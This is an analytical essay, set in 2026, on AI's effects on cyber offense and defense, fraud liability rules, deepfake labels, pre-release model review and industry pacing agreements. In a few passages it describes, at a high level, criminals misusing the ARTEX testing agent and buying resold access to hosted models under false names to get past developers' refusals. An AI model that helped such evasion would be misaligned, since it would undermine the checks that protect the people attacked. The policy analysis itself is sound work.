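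*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said the change had "been great", and that soldiers using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He was defending his own decision. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could accomplish as much as four hours on government systems, but blamed the difference more on the government's restrictions on agents and email access than on its choice of model.

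A private customer that dislikes a supplier's limits can only take its business elsewhere. Israel was mostly in that position in September 2025, when Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit after reports that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The Guardian reported that the unit had quickly moved the data and planned to use Amazon's cloud. The US government, by contrast, could also threaten an American supplier's sales to other customers. In the formula, such a buyer adds a large L to the ordinary loss of a customer, and the supplier may incur that L for keeping a constraint instead of breaking one.

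Anthropic had some bargaining power because Claude was at first the only such model on classified networks. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake. The Pentagon now has several suppliers that have accepted its terms, so the next company to refuse a use will be much easier to replace.

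## Checking whether attackers or defenders get new cyber capabilities first

Anthropic and the Pentagon could describe the uses they disagreed about, but in computer security the permitted use and the forbidden one often look the same. A software company asks a model to find flaws in its program to fix them, and a criminal asks the same thing to break in. Both requests require the same skill, so a developer can't easily train a model to help one side and refuse the other.

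Attackers drop one constraint, the law against breaking into other people's computers. Defenders can't match them by breaking into something in return, so matching, m, has to come from finding and fixing flaws before attackers use them. Speed therefore matters more here than in most of the other settings.

### What each side has that the other lacks

A defender has to fix every flaw on every machine, because an attacker needs only one. If a company with 5,000 computers installs an update on 99% of them, 50 are still open to attack.

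Defenders have advantages too. They usually have the source code, the human-readable text of a program, while attackers often have to work from the finished product. Defenders can also test their own systems as often as they like without hiding, and can use the best hosted models under their own names. After a break-in, an intruder has to take several more steps to reach anything valuable, and the defender may need to notice only one of them, so the saying that an attacker needs only one flaw is less true at that stage.

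Dave Chismon, a technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks attackers can use AI more freely for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his two reasons. The first is that an attack either works or doesn't, which gives an automated tool a clear signal to learn from, while defensive work often has no clear sign of success. The second is that a failed attack does the attacker little harm, while a bad fix can shut down the business it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

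Chismon's argument applies much more to changing live systems than to finding flaws in code, because defenders can search for flaws in a copy. AI may therefore help defenders find problems faster than they can safely fix them.

### How the balance can change direction

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides put more effort into finding flaws. They were interested in zero days, which are flaws that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. In their simplest model, a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D. If neither side's finds depend on the other's, the attacker can expect this many zero days:

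zero days = A × (N − D)/N

Suppose there are ten flaws and each side finds two. The defender has missed 80% of all flaws, so on average the attacker has 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 flaws that still work. If each side finds five, the attacker has 2.5 on average, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has none. More effort on both sides first helps the attacker and then helps the defender, a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

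The model assumes that a flaw disappears once the defender finds it. In reality, someone has to write a fix and every user has to install it. The last column below uses a modified formula for an organisation that installs only half the fixes.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Usable by the attacker if every fix is installed | Usable if half the fixes are installed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
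| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

The organisation that installs every fix becomes safer once each side finds more than half the flaws, while the other only becomes less safe as more flaws are found. The last column probably understates the risk to the other organisation, because attackers can learn from a published fix that there was a flaw and roughly where to look.

Two other assumptions could change the result. If attackers and defenders use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap would favour the defender. But the number of flaws in the model is fixed, while programmers and their AI tools keep writing new ones, so defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than new code adds them.

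Newer models are less reassuring. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), attackers' AI strengthens attacks and can also make the defender's AI less useful. The second effect is zero until the defender has invested in AI, so early results from defensive tools may look better than later ones. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) compares spending on finding flaws with spending on responding faster to break-ins. In one example where attacks are very cheap, the best plan puts all the extra money into response. Intruders' expected time in the defender's systems is then 62% lower, and total costs are 38% lower, than for a defender who can only spend more on finding flaws.

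These results come from equations, and nobody knows how many flaws a real system contains. People also use "balance" to mean different things, such as the cost of an attack, its difficulty or the damage it does. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points this out and doubts that it is very useful to ask which side is ahead overall. The table suggests the narrower question of how quickly a particular defender installs fixes.

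### What agencies reported in autumn 2026

For most of the year, AI's effect was easier to see in the number of software fixes than in the number of attacks. In early November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the team behind the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks using such flaws.

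On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers used agent software that security testers had built for authorised work, and ran it on cheap open models or through access bought from illegal resellers. They exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

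The two statements could both be true. Some attackers who used AI in November may have used older tools in August, in which case AI-assisted attacks could have risen faster than attacks as a whole. The NCSC published no count, so outsiders can't check this. It also described the current tools as noisy and easy to detect, so quieter attacks may be missing from its records.

Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose from under seven to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't separate those from the rest. A single break-in at a shared supplier can also lead dozens of its customers to file reports, so the number of successful attacks may have risen much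 less than the number of reports.

The FBI followed on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which warned of campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world but named no victims. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) adds that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. A person still chooses the targets and supervises the work, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

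Both agencies singled out ARTEX, a free tool for testing network security that criminals began to misuse within weeks of its July release. In an earlier alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI said that ARTEX let people with minimal expertise attack many targets at once, and that some intruders had gained high-level access in under three hours. In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people.

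ARTEX also shows how hard it is to withdraw such a tool. Its developer took it down on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version remained available. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet by late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the takedown. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count doesn't measure criminal use alone.

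Together, the reports are good evidence that AI has lowered the added cost, c, of ordinary attacks. They are much weaker evidence of an advantage, because none says how much money the attackers made or how much of it they would have made without AI.

### How defenders handled the PHP flaws

The PHP flaws of October 2026 are a more detailed test, since defenders found them first and had months to prepare. PHP is a free programming language that runs on about 70% of websites, and the flaws had been in it for more than a decade. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, reports that researchers found several bugs in 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them, so the bugs went unfixed. In 2026 the security firm Calif, with help from AI, showed that attackers could use them to take over a web server.

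Calif told the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language. They then spent months arranging for the largest web hosts to get the fixes before the public did. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, depends on everyone keeping quiet until the agreed date, which was Thursday 22 October.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
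| 20 October | Details leak through an anonymous post and screenshots |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes a day early |
| Hours later | Mass scanning and attack attempts begin |

The leak came from several people who decided not to wait. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, says the rumours were right about how serious the flaws were but wrong about most of the details, including the commonly recommended temporary fix. For a day, administrators could have followed that advice and still been exposed.

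At least one attacker didn't need the leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempt to four days before the release. Whittaker thinks skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. Independent discovery would support the idea that similar tools lead attackers and defenders to the same flaws, but one early attempt isn't enough to confirm it.

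The fixes were harder for some operators to install than for others. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked. Large hosts could update thousands of customers' sites at once, and many had done so before the leak, while the owner of a single old server had to learn about the problem from the news.

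The mass break-ins that many experts expected did not happen. Whittaker attributes this to the early work with the big hosts, but also to luck, because the flaws were difficult to exploit. The headline of Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, describes the exploit as ravaging servers, which goes further than the other accounts support. Millions of sites may still be unpatched, though.

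The case favours defenders overall, but it also shows how few resources they can have. Reuters reported that the PHP Foundation had one full-time staff member. Bug reports are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same. AI can write reports far faster than a volunteer can read them, so for much free software the limiting factor is now the time people have to check and fix each flaw.

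### Who gets the best models early

Defender-first access means giving a capable model to people who protect systems before its general release. The two largest programmes admit people in different ways.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding software flaws to release to everyone. It named eleven outside partners, all American, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model on their own code and on open-source software that many others depend on. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to groups that support the security of open-source software.

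OpenAI relied more on checking identities. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, individuals can verify their identity and companies can apply for their teams. Those who pass get a model that refuses fewer security requests. In April, OpenAI added a version that refuses even fewer, for users who pass further checks. This approach can admit many more people than a list of partners, but it also makes it easier for a criminal with a convincing identity to get in.

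Both programmes have led to fixes. Mozilla said a single release of its Firefox browser in April fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The same month, OpenAI said its security tool had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 critical or high-severity flaws in various programs. These are the companies' own counts, and nobody knows how many of the flaws attackers would have found. Still, fixed flaws are better evidence of a benefit than discovered ones, which may remain unfixed. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws and maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of them.

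Neither company listed small hospitals among its likely customers. They benefit indirectly when Microsoft fixes Windows or Mozilla fixes Firefox, if they install the updates. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that such benefits reach only part of an organisation's systems. Most organisations also run software and equipment that they set up themselves, and no large company will check those. A model can help check them, but someone has to know what to ask and have time to act on the answers.

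In an open letter in the summer, more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that defenders had a "limited window" to prepare. Hospitals were among the organisations at risk, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). Companies that sell AI security tools gain from such warnings, but readers can easily check the timing in this one against how fast open-weight models improve.

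### How long the lead lasts

The defenders' lead lasts at most until open-weight models catch up. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to eight months. Both estimates are about a year old and measure general ability rather than hacking ability, so the lag in hacking could be longer or shorter. Open-weight models were still some months behind at the end of 2026, which is consistent with both estimates.

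For a rough estimate, suppose vetted defenders get a model two months before its general release, and open-weight models match it three to eight months after release. The defenders' lead is then five to ten months. If a software maker uses the first two months to find and fix a flaw, its customers have three to eight months to install the update. That is plenty of time for a firm that updates within a week, but a hospital that takes nine months is too late even if open-weight models take the full eight months to catch up.

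Attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight model if they can buy access to a hosted one. A reseller opens accounts under false names or with stolen details, then passes on requests from people the developer would have turned away. In the example, an attacker who buys resold access on release day eliminates the three-to-eight-month lead that the developer's customers would have had. The model's refusals still apply, and the developer can close the accounts, but it is hard to tell who is making which request when a reseller mixes requests from many people. Only the two-month lead before release remains, and only if the vetted users don't share their access. Government review of models before release could lengthen that period.

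Resold access also helps open-weight models catch up by making distillation easier. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which is usually much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers itself. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so no single account would have needed to look especially busy. The accusation comes from a competitor, and people disagree about how much distillation contributes. Reuters reported in November that, according to one US official, Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

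Competitors can't copy a model's answers if its developer keeps it private, which is another reason why early access for a small group may extend the lead. But this secrecy also excludes most defenders. A wider programme protects more organisations directly, although it leaks sooner.

A lead in general ability helps only with flaws that weaker models can't find, so it matters most for deeply buried ones such as those in PHP. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that as a field nears a performance ceiling, having the better model may stop protecting anyone. That was already true for many of the weaknesses in the NCSC's reports. Finding a forgotten password or an unprotected connection doesn't take the world's best model, so a better model gives no advantage there, and only ordinary good practice helps.

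Defenders will also have to act faster on any lead they get. On 1 December the NCSC advised organisations to install fixes within hours and to connect fewer systems to the internet, after two AI models solved the hardest simulated network that the AI Security Institute had built. The network had no flaw planted for them to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

### Which defenders come out ahead

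Large software makers and cloud companies are probably gaining on attackers, at least in the products they control. They have the source code, early access to the best models and the staff to write fixes, and they can often install those fixes for their customers. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, they may be approaching the point where more effort on both sides helps the defender. The counts of fixed flaws and the PHP case moderately support this. Attackers could still get in through stolen passwords or a supplier.

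The outcome is less certain for a large firm that mainly buys its software. It can respond at night and test its own network with AI, but it has thousands of systems and some will be old. Much depends on how fast it installs fixes and cuts off intruders. The FBI now wants organisations to let software automatically revoke stolen passwords and isolate affected machines, with staff reviewing the decisions afterwards (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). This is sensible where a mistake is easy to reverse, such as locking the wrong account.

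For a small hospital, the answer is probably the opposite. It may have one or two people looking after all its IT, scanners that only the manufacturer can update, and wards that can't go an afternoon without computers. A mistaken automatic shutdown could delay treatment. As with personalised phishing, cheap AI also makes small targets worth attacking. This judgement rests mostly on reasoning about costs, because the autumn reports don't group victims by size.

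The hospital can improve its defences without its own AI programme. It can require a second proof of identity at login, disconnect what doesn't need to be online, keep backups that an intruder can't reach, and move email and records to a provider that installs security fixes itself. But relying on a provider concentrates the risk. In one of the ARTEX campaigns, attackers broke into a service used for cloud backups and then tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers.

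## Choosing an intervention that changes the payoff

A small hospital can protect its own computers, but it can do nothing about the resellers, banks and platforms that help make attacks on it profitable. Governments can, and so can the intermediaries themselves. They have many measures to choose from, and a popular one can easily miss the point where an operation makes its money. Working through five steps in order reduces that risk:

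1. Find the limiting step.
2. Find out who controls it.
3. Ask what the controller earns from the abuse, and what stopping it would cost them.
4. Choose which term of the formula to change: the share of the gain that others cancel (m), the added cost (c), the chance of getting caught (p), the loss if caught (L) or the loss from disapproval (r).
5. Check where the activity will go next, and how much it would earn there.

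Suppose a criminal phones people, pretends to work for their bank and persuades them to move their savings to a "safe" account. AI can write the script and imitate a bank employee's voice, but if models became stricter, the criminal could switch to an open-weight model or hire callers. The criminal's return is limited to the money they can move into an account and out again before anyone stops it. The victim's bank and the bank that holds the criminal's account control that step. In Britain, the receiving bank usually lost nothing when stolen money arrived, so it had little reason to look for it. The intervention should therefore target m, which the banks will change if they have to share the loss.

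### Making banks repay victims

A liability shift makes an intermediary bear losses it could have prevented. Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to repay people whom criminals trick into sending money (authorised push payment, or APP, fraud). Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) sets out the terms. The sending and receiving firms split each repayment equally, up to £85,000 a claim, normally within five business days. The sending firm may deduct up to £100 and may refuse customers who took too little care, unless they were vulnerable. The rule does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or most transfers between a person's own accounts.

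Suppose £1 million of stolen money passes through a bank's accounts each year, and better checks would halve that for £200,000. A bank that owes victims nothing loses £200,000 by installing the checks. If it has to repay half of every loss, the checks cut its repayments from £500,000 to £250,000, which is more than they cost.

Victims now get more of their money back. Under the earlier voluntary code, member firms repaid 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, while most firms outside it repaid 17%. Across the market, the share repaid rose from 54% before the rule to 65% after it. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which wrote the rule, reports 88% for the 18 months to March 2026, but it counts only losses that qualify. Frontier Economics, the consultancy it hired to evaluate the scheme, mostly counts the excluded losses too. For someone who has just lost money and doesn't yet know whether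 the loss qualifies, 65% is the better guide. Individual firms repaid between 21% and 94%, although some of the difference comes from how they keep records.

It is harder to say whether the rule reduced fraud. Frontier Economics found that the value of scams was about 21% lower in the year after the rule began than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. But losses rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, according to figures from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported by Payment Expert (2026). Much of the conflict comes from timing, because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the money leaves the victim's account. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims banks closed in 2025 concerned payments made before the rule existed.

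That explanation works less well for 2026. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that losses to this kind of fraud rose 22% and cases rose 25% in the first half of the year. Old investment scams may explain some of the extra losses but can hardly explain the extra cases, about 69% of which were purchase scams, where the buyer usually learns fairly soon that the goods aren't coming. UK Finance's figures also include payments abroad and by larger companies, which the rule doesn't cover. But Frontier Economics' data stop in September 2025, and the number of scam payments had already started climbing again that spring, mostly in small amounts. Fraud probably fell in the first year and may well have risen since.

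Frontier Economics had no control group, because the rule applied to every firm at once. Its best evidence that the rule caused the fall is that the firms with the most to lose improved most. The five firms whose accounts had received the most scam money, relative to their size, cut that rate by 52–94%. The five that had received the least cut it by no more than 23%, and some didn't cut it at all. Firms tend to improve after an unusually bad year even without a new rule, but the worst had received 25 to 40 times as much as the best, which is too large a gap for bad luck to explain.

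Some of the fraud moved. Losses on scam payments abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and those on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges from roughly £59 million to £153 million, although the second increase began before the rule was final. How much of this to blame on the rule decides whether it was worth having:

| Effect per year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fall in scams measured so far | +£73 million |
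| Payment firms' extra costs | −£44 million to −£56 million |
| Estimated fall in scams not yet reported | +£18 million |
| Rise in scam payments abroad, if the rule caused all of it | −£39 million |
| Total | −£4 million to +£8 million |

Frontier Economics thinks the true balance is probably positive, because AI and the growth of online payments would have increased fraud without the rule. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

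There is little sign that repayment makes people careless, which is a common objection to it. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of care. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew the rule existed, and people who don't know about a guarantee can't become careless because of it. Carelessness could increase as more people learn about the rule.

The rule leaves out the companies that put criminals in touch with victims. In the first half of 2026, 58% of cases began on online platforms and 16% over telephone networks, and each channel accounted for a third of the losses. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) credits the rule with better outcomes for victims and calls for the largest platforms to face the strongest duties. UK Finance's members have an interest in sharing the cost, but they have a point. Banks have a reason to stop scam payments, whereas a platform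 can earn billions from the ads that lead to them, as Meta's documents showed. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to publish data on which platforms fraudsters use, but this alone may not achieve much, since Frontier Economics found little evidence that publishing similar data about banks had changed their behaviour.

### Two other ways to divide the loss

Singapore and Australia ask whether a company did its job before making it pay.

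| | Britain | Singapore | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2024 | December 2024 | Mostly March 2027 |
| Companies covered | Payment firms | Banks, telecoms | Banks, telecoms, digital platforms |
| Losses covered | Domestic payments that victims were tricked into making | Unauthorised payments after phishing | Scams involving the designated services |
| If the company met its duties | It still pays | It pays nothing | It has a defence, except perhaps for small losses |

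Singapore's scheme began on 16 December 2024 (Goh and Tok). IMDA, the country's media and telecoms regulator, describes it as a waterfall. If the bank breached one of its duties, such as watching for fraud, the bank pays. If the bank met its duties but the telephone company didn't, the telephone company pays. If both complied, the victim gets nothing under the scheme. Companies therefore know exactly what they have to do, but have no financial reason to do more. In Britain, by contrast, a bank that already meets every requirement still gains by finding a new way to spot a scam.

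The Singaporean scheme also misses most scams. It covers unauthorised transactions that arise from phishing (IMDA, 2023). But victims made or approved the transfer themselves in 79% of scam cases in the first half of 2025, according to the Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026).

Singapore's scam losses have nevertheless fallen, from S$500.2 million in the first half of 2025 to about S$410.6 million a year later, according to Xinhua's *Singapore Scam, Cybercrime Cases Fall 17.9 Pct In H1* (2026). The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) credits measures that include orders to Apple, Google and Meta to combat impersonation. Since losses fell 18% under a scheme that excludes most scams, repayment may not account for all of Britain's 21% fall.

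Australia is trying to cover the whole chain, starting with banks, telecoms and key digital platforms, according to the Australian Treasury's *Albanese Government steps up industry protections to stop scams* (2026). These companies will have to take "reasonable steps" against scams, which industry codes will spell out, according to Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation*. Gilbert + Tobin (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum penalty at A$50 million per breach and notes that victims will be able to sue. The government also wants automatic repayment of verified losses below A$3,000, because investigating a small claim can cost more than paying it.

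In theory, this framework is the best match for how scams work, because it covers the companies that profit from scam ads. But a victim may have to show which of three companies failed, and each can blame the others. A single complaints body will handle all three industries, which should help. Most duties start on 31 March 2027, according to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*, so there are no results yet.

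### Labels on political ads

Disclosure laws are meant to raise r by making advertisers tell voters when an ad contains AI-made material. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 28 US states with laws on political deepfakes by late 2025. Most require a label, while Minnesota and Texas ban some deepfakes. The Federal Election Commission declined in 2024 to write a national rule for AI ads.

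Legal coverage is patchy even within a state. Texas's 2019 law applies only to deepfake videos published within 30 days of an election, and the first fake of James Talarico appeared outside that window, about eight months before the November vote. The Wesleyan Media Project found that 73% of AI ads carried no disclaimer, but some of those ads may have run in places or at times where no law required one, so the figure is not a rate of lawbreaking.

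Courts have limited how far such laws can go. Christopher Kohls, who had used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice in a parody campaign video, sued California in 2024 over two of them. One banned deceptive election deepfakes for 120 days before a vote and allowed parodies only with a label, in type so large that it would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez blocked most of that law in October 2024 and struck it down the following August for violating free speech. He also struck down the other law, which required large platforms to block or label such material, because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

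A narrower rule, such as requiring a short notice about AI on paid political ads, is more likely to survive a court challenge. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld the requirement that political ads identify who paid for them. An AI notice resembles that requirement far more than it resembles a ban on parody.

The larger problem is that campaigns that label their ads lose some support, while those that ignore the law avoid that loss unless someone enforces the law before the vote. Campaigns can treat a small fine two years later as an ordinary expense. States could make the companies that sell the advertising responsible for labeling, since they are easier to find and have more to lose. But federal law forbids broadcasters to censor candidates' own ads, so this would work better against outside groups. Even full compliance would not prevent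 all of the damage, because many viewers are influenced by a video they know is fake.

### Review before release

A government can also examine a powerful model before the public gets it. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

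Later events looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. This criticism is persuasive because a company that has seen a rival's products withdrawn has a strong reason to cooperate.

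An acknowledged licensing system could at least include published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether reviewers have found dangers that developers missed, or rule out favouritism. Favouritism is a real concern because the government also buys models and has fought one supplier over its terms. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon dispute influenced the June withdrawal, but companies can't check because the process is secret.

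The security benefit of the 30-day review depends on who can use the model during that time and what they do with it. If only officials have access, attackers and software makers wait equally long, and nobody outside government has used the model to fix anything. If vetted defenders also have access, their lead over open-weight models grows by up to a month, which helps only those who install fixes promptly. The review also covers only developers within the government's reach, so it doesn't affect a deployer who already uses a Chinese open-weight model.

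### Agreements among rivals

Repayment rules and labels reduce what a deployer gains by dropping a constraint. An agreement instead assures each rival that the others will hold back too, which helps when competition leaves them all worse off.

American cigarette makers were once in roughly that position. Much of their television advertising moved smokers from one brand to another, and no company could safely stop alone. In 1969 they offered to stop broadcast advertising together if Congress protected them from antitrust law. Congress instead banned the ads starting in January 1971. The companies saved money at first, then spent more on print and billboards. *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (Eckard, 1991) concluded that the ban had weakened competition among brands. An agreement can end a wasteful contest and still protect the firms that already lead the market.

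Agreements hold best when there are few parties, each can see what the others do, and all of them lose if the agreement collapses. In the earlier example of two firms, a firm that faked endorsements alone gained $5,000, but if both faked them, each lost $5,000. Suppose the firms agree to stop, and the contest repeats every month. If one cheats and its rival notices after a month and starts faking again, the cheater gains $5,000 once and then loses $5,000 every month. If the rival takes six months to notice, the cheater gains $30,000 and takes another six months to lose it, so cheating pays if the contest ends in less than a year. Election campaigns have a fixed end, so a pact between candidates is weakest in the final weeks, when breaking it could do the most damage.

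The companies building the most capable AI meet some of these conditions. Only a handful exist, and a catastrophe would hurt the company that caused it along with everyone else, though the companies disagree about how likely one is. Visibility is a bigger problem. In November 2026 the evaluator METR estimated, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could accelerate other developers. The details that would prove a company is keeping to a limit may be the ones its rivals would most like to copy. An inspector that all the companies trust could see the details without passing them on, but the public would then have to trust the inspector.

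Many people in the AI industry want an arrangement like this. In July 2026 more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories are requesting the means to slow down, which is more modest than requesting a pause. They also recognise that an employee, or even a whole company, can't do this alone. In Gan's illustrative model, when one laboratory slowed down, its rivals responded only partially.

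Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation that would require frontier laboratories to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

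David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that an industry has turned regulation to its own advantage, usually by making it harder for new companies to compete. Fixed costs can have this effect even if nobody intends it. A $5 million audit would equal 0.04% of the $14 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic reported in February, but 10% of the revenue of a start-up that makes $50 million. Amodei's rules are for frontier laboratories, so they would not apply to most small companies until those companies tried to become frontier laboratories themselves.

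The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, since it would first delay whoever is ahead, and Anthropic is among the leaders. But if each follower has to wait just as long when it reaches the same point, the leaders stay ahead. Sacks's charge is a reason to examine whom each rule would burden, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented.

Antitrust law is a separate difficulty. The Associated Press reported that on 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Subscribers have something to lose from such an agreement, because companies that agree to improve their products more slowly have less need to compete for customers.

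The suit looks weak if speeches are its only evidence. Plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and US law generally lets rivals campaign together for legislation. A private pact to train models more slowly would be much riskier legally. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court refused to accept safety as a defence. Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could let companies share test results and warnings while leaving limits on training speed to legislators.

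Legislation would also bind American companies that would rather not sign, but not Chinese developers, which is why the employees asked for an international effort. It also can't recall an open-weight model after its release.

Agreements are least effective against people who benefit from everyone else's restraint. A spammer gains nothing by promising to stop. If Talarico and Ken Paxton had agreed not to publish deepfakes of each other, Citizens for Sanity could have kept publishing them, and Paxton might have gained from ads he had promised not to make. An agreement can reach outsiders like these only if its parties control something the outsiders need. Card networks' rules hurt sellers of counterfeit software who had never agreed to them, because those sellers needed a bank.

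### Three interventions in the worked example

In the original example, the firm with the faked endorsements kept $6,000 of its $10,000 gross gain and, after $5,000 in costs and expected losses, ended up $1,000 ahead. Three interventions change that as follows:

| Intervention | What it changes | If it reaches the firm | If the firm gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform must repay deceived buyers | The platform cancels 60% of the gain | −$1,000 | +$600, after paying $400 to move to another platform |
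| The law requires an AI label | Lost custom rises from $1,000 to $2,500 | −$500 | +$500, with a 10% chance of an extra $5,000 fine |
| Rivals agree to ban fakes | A 20% chance of a $15,000 penalty | −$2,000 | +$1,000, if it never signed |

The figures are invented, but they show why step 5 matters. Every intervention works on a firm that stays within its reach but fails if the firm can leave cheaply. The agreement looks strongest in one column and weakest in the other. A government that expects the firm to move would do better to extend the repayment rule to more platforms than to increase the amount each one repays.

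Better AI can also make an intervention less effective. If new tools double the gross gain to $20,000 and nothing else changes, the firm under the repayment rule keeps $8,000 of it and ends up $3,000 ahead. The platform would then have to cancel 75% to bring the firm's advantage to zero. A rule that requires a result, such as full repayment, adjusts to this better than a list of required precautions, because the platform owes more as the fraud grows.

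### Comparing the interventions

Payment controls, seller lists, advertiser verification and early access for defenders can be set beside the newer measures:

| Intervention | Main terms | Evidence that it works | Where the activity goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing sellers' bank accounts | c, L | Good for counterfeit software, weak for pharmacies | Other banks, false business codes |
| Public lists of authorised ad sellers (ads.txt) | m | Good on adoption, weak on fraudsters' income | Invented sites, apps |
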